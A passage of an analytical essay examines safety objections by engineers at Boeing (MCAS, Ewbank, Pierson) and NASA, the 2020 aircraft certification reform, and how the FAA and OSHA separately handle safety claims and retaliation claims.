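In its final report on the aircraft, the House transportation committee (2020) described a December 2015 email in which a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The engineer sent it almost three years before the first crash, but Boeing kept the design. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often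 pressure changed a finding, but it was a warning that Boeing could have acted on.

### What happened to Ewbank and Pierson

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, worked on flight deck systems while the company was developing the MAX. In 2019, after both crashes, he filed an internal ethics complaint about decisions made years earlier. According to the Seattle Times, which obtained the complaint, he alleged that managers had rejected a backup system for calculating airspeed because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. The system, similar to one Boeing already had on its 787, could have helped detect false readings from the kind of sensor that set off MCAS.

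Ewbank wrote that nobody could be certain the system would have prevented the crashes. Its benefit depended on how Boeing would have designed the system and whether it would have been connected to MCAS. In June 2020 he wrote to a Senate committee, arguing that the aircraft's problems went beyond MCAS. In 2022 Congress required Boeing to add a further angle-sensor check to the MAX fleet. This was a related improvement, but there is no clear evidence that Ewbank's complaint led to it.

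Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX, objected before either crash. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme to warn that late parts, overtime and tired workers were threatening quality, and recommended stopping the production line. He wrote that his "internal warning bells" were going off. They met the following month, but Boeing didn't stop the line, and Pierson retired in August. After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed a few weeks after he contacted the board. He described these events to the House transportation committee in December 2019.

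Pierson objected to conditions in the factory, but the main fault that investigators found was in the design of MCAS, so his warning was not a prediction of the crashes. Ethiopian investigators later blamed a production defect for the false sensor reading on the Ethiopian flight, but American investigators disagreed and thought the aircraft had probably hit a bird. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because workers at Renton had not replaced its bolts. That supports his general concern about the factory, though it can't show that stopping the line in 2018 would have prevented any of these accidents.

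### What the 2020 reform changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegated certification but tried to give the employees who do it more independence. The FAA must now approve each new employee an aircraft manufacturer selects for this work and provide FAA advisers for these employees to consult. A supervisor who interferes with the employees' official duties breaks the law. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it lets a manufacturer approve a critical design feature. Had this rule applied to MCAS, the FAA would have had to examine Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault.

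Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can control an aircraft without a direct command from its pilots. This duty may help as much as the protections for staff, because an objection inside the company can't reach the regulator's experts if they don't know the disputed system exists.

The law also created an expert panel to examine manufacturers' safety cultures. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with or retaliate against the employees who act for the FAA. But it found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who loses work first.

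### Separating the safety question from the retaliation claim

The federal whistleblower programme for aviation workers dates from 2000 and is usually called AIR21, after the law that created it. The 2020 reform made clear that it covers employees of aircraft manufacturers and their contractors and suppliers.

A worker who suffers retaliation has 90 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. OSHA investigates the retaliation and can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages. OSHA passes the safety allegation to the FAA, which investigates whether anyone broke aviation rules and can order corrections or seek penalties. A worker who has suffered no retaliation can report a safety problem directly to the FAA.

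The FAA and OSHA can reach different conclusions about complaints from the same person. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, complained that the company was losing track of defective parts and had retaliated against him for raising the problem. In 2017 the FAA confirmed that at least 53 such parts were missing and told Boeing to take action. OSHA later rejected his retaliation complaint, and he was still challenging that decision when he died in March 2024. Counts of substantiated complaints are therefore of little use unless they specify which agency upheld each complaint and whether it ruled on safety or retaliation.

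The separation also means that a worker whose safety concern turns out to be wrong can still win a retaliation claim if the concern was reasonable, so the claim can be decided before the technical question is settled. Under California's SB 53, the hypothetical engineer could sue over retaliation, but no technical agency would have a duty to find out whether the 1% claim was true.

### Which objections changed a decision

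| Objection | What it changed in time | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol withheld its approval until the managers' private discussion | Charts, a fax recommending launch, and testimony |
| Columbia, 2003 | Nothing, because NASA withdrew the request for images | Emails, including one that Rocha never sent to managers |
| Discovery, 2006 | Nothing, though the Administrator heard the objection | Two recorded refusals |
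| Starliner, 2024 | Doubts about the thrusters kept the crew off the return flight | An investigation report |
| MCAS sensor question, 2015 | Nothing | An email |
| Pierson, 2018 | Nothing | Emails and testimony to Congress |
| Ewbank, 2019 | Nothing, because he filed the complaint after the crashes | An ethics complaint and a letter to the Senate |

Whether an objection succeeded did not depend only on written procedures. Thiokol's engineers had no formal dissent process, but they came close to stopping the Challenger launch because NASA normally needed the contractor's approval. The engineers would have had much more power if managers had needed their written agreement to reverse the recommendation, or had been obliged to tell Aldrich about it. In the Starliner dispute, senior officials heard the doubts before making the decision and had a safe alternative. In the other cases, the emails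 and testimony helped investigators afterwards, but no one had to answer the concerns in time.

Investigators study disasters far more closely than flights that land safely, so their reports contain an unusual number of warnings that proved right. Even the warnings about Challenger were less certain than they now seem. McDonald, who opposed the launch, told the Rogers Commission that the temperature data were "not totally conclusive".

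Rockwell, the contractor that built the shuttle orbiter, also objected to the same launch, because it worried that ice on the launch pad could break loose and damage the orbiter's heat protection. The head of its space division told his staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. At the meeting on the morning of the launch, his representative said only that Rockwell couldn't assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's managers took this as a reservation about a small extra risk and went ahead.

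The commission found that the ice hadn't caused the accident. If the booster joint had held, Rockwell's objection might now look needless, and the launch sensible. The commission still thought that NASA had been wrong to proceed with so much ice on the pad, and that Rockwell's recommendation had been ambiguous. A manager who hears "We cannot assure that it is safe" has to guess whether the speaker wants the launch stopped. Rockwell should have told NASA not to launch until the ice was gone.
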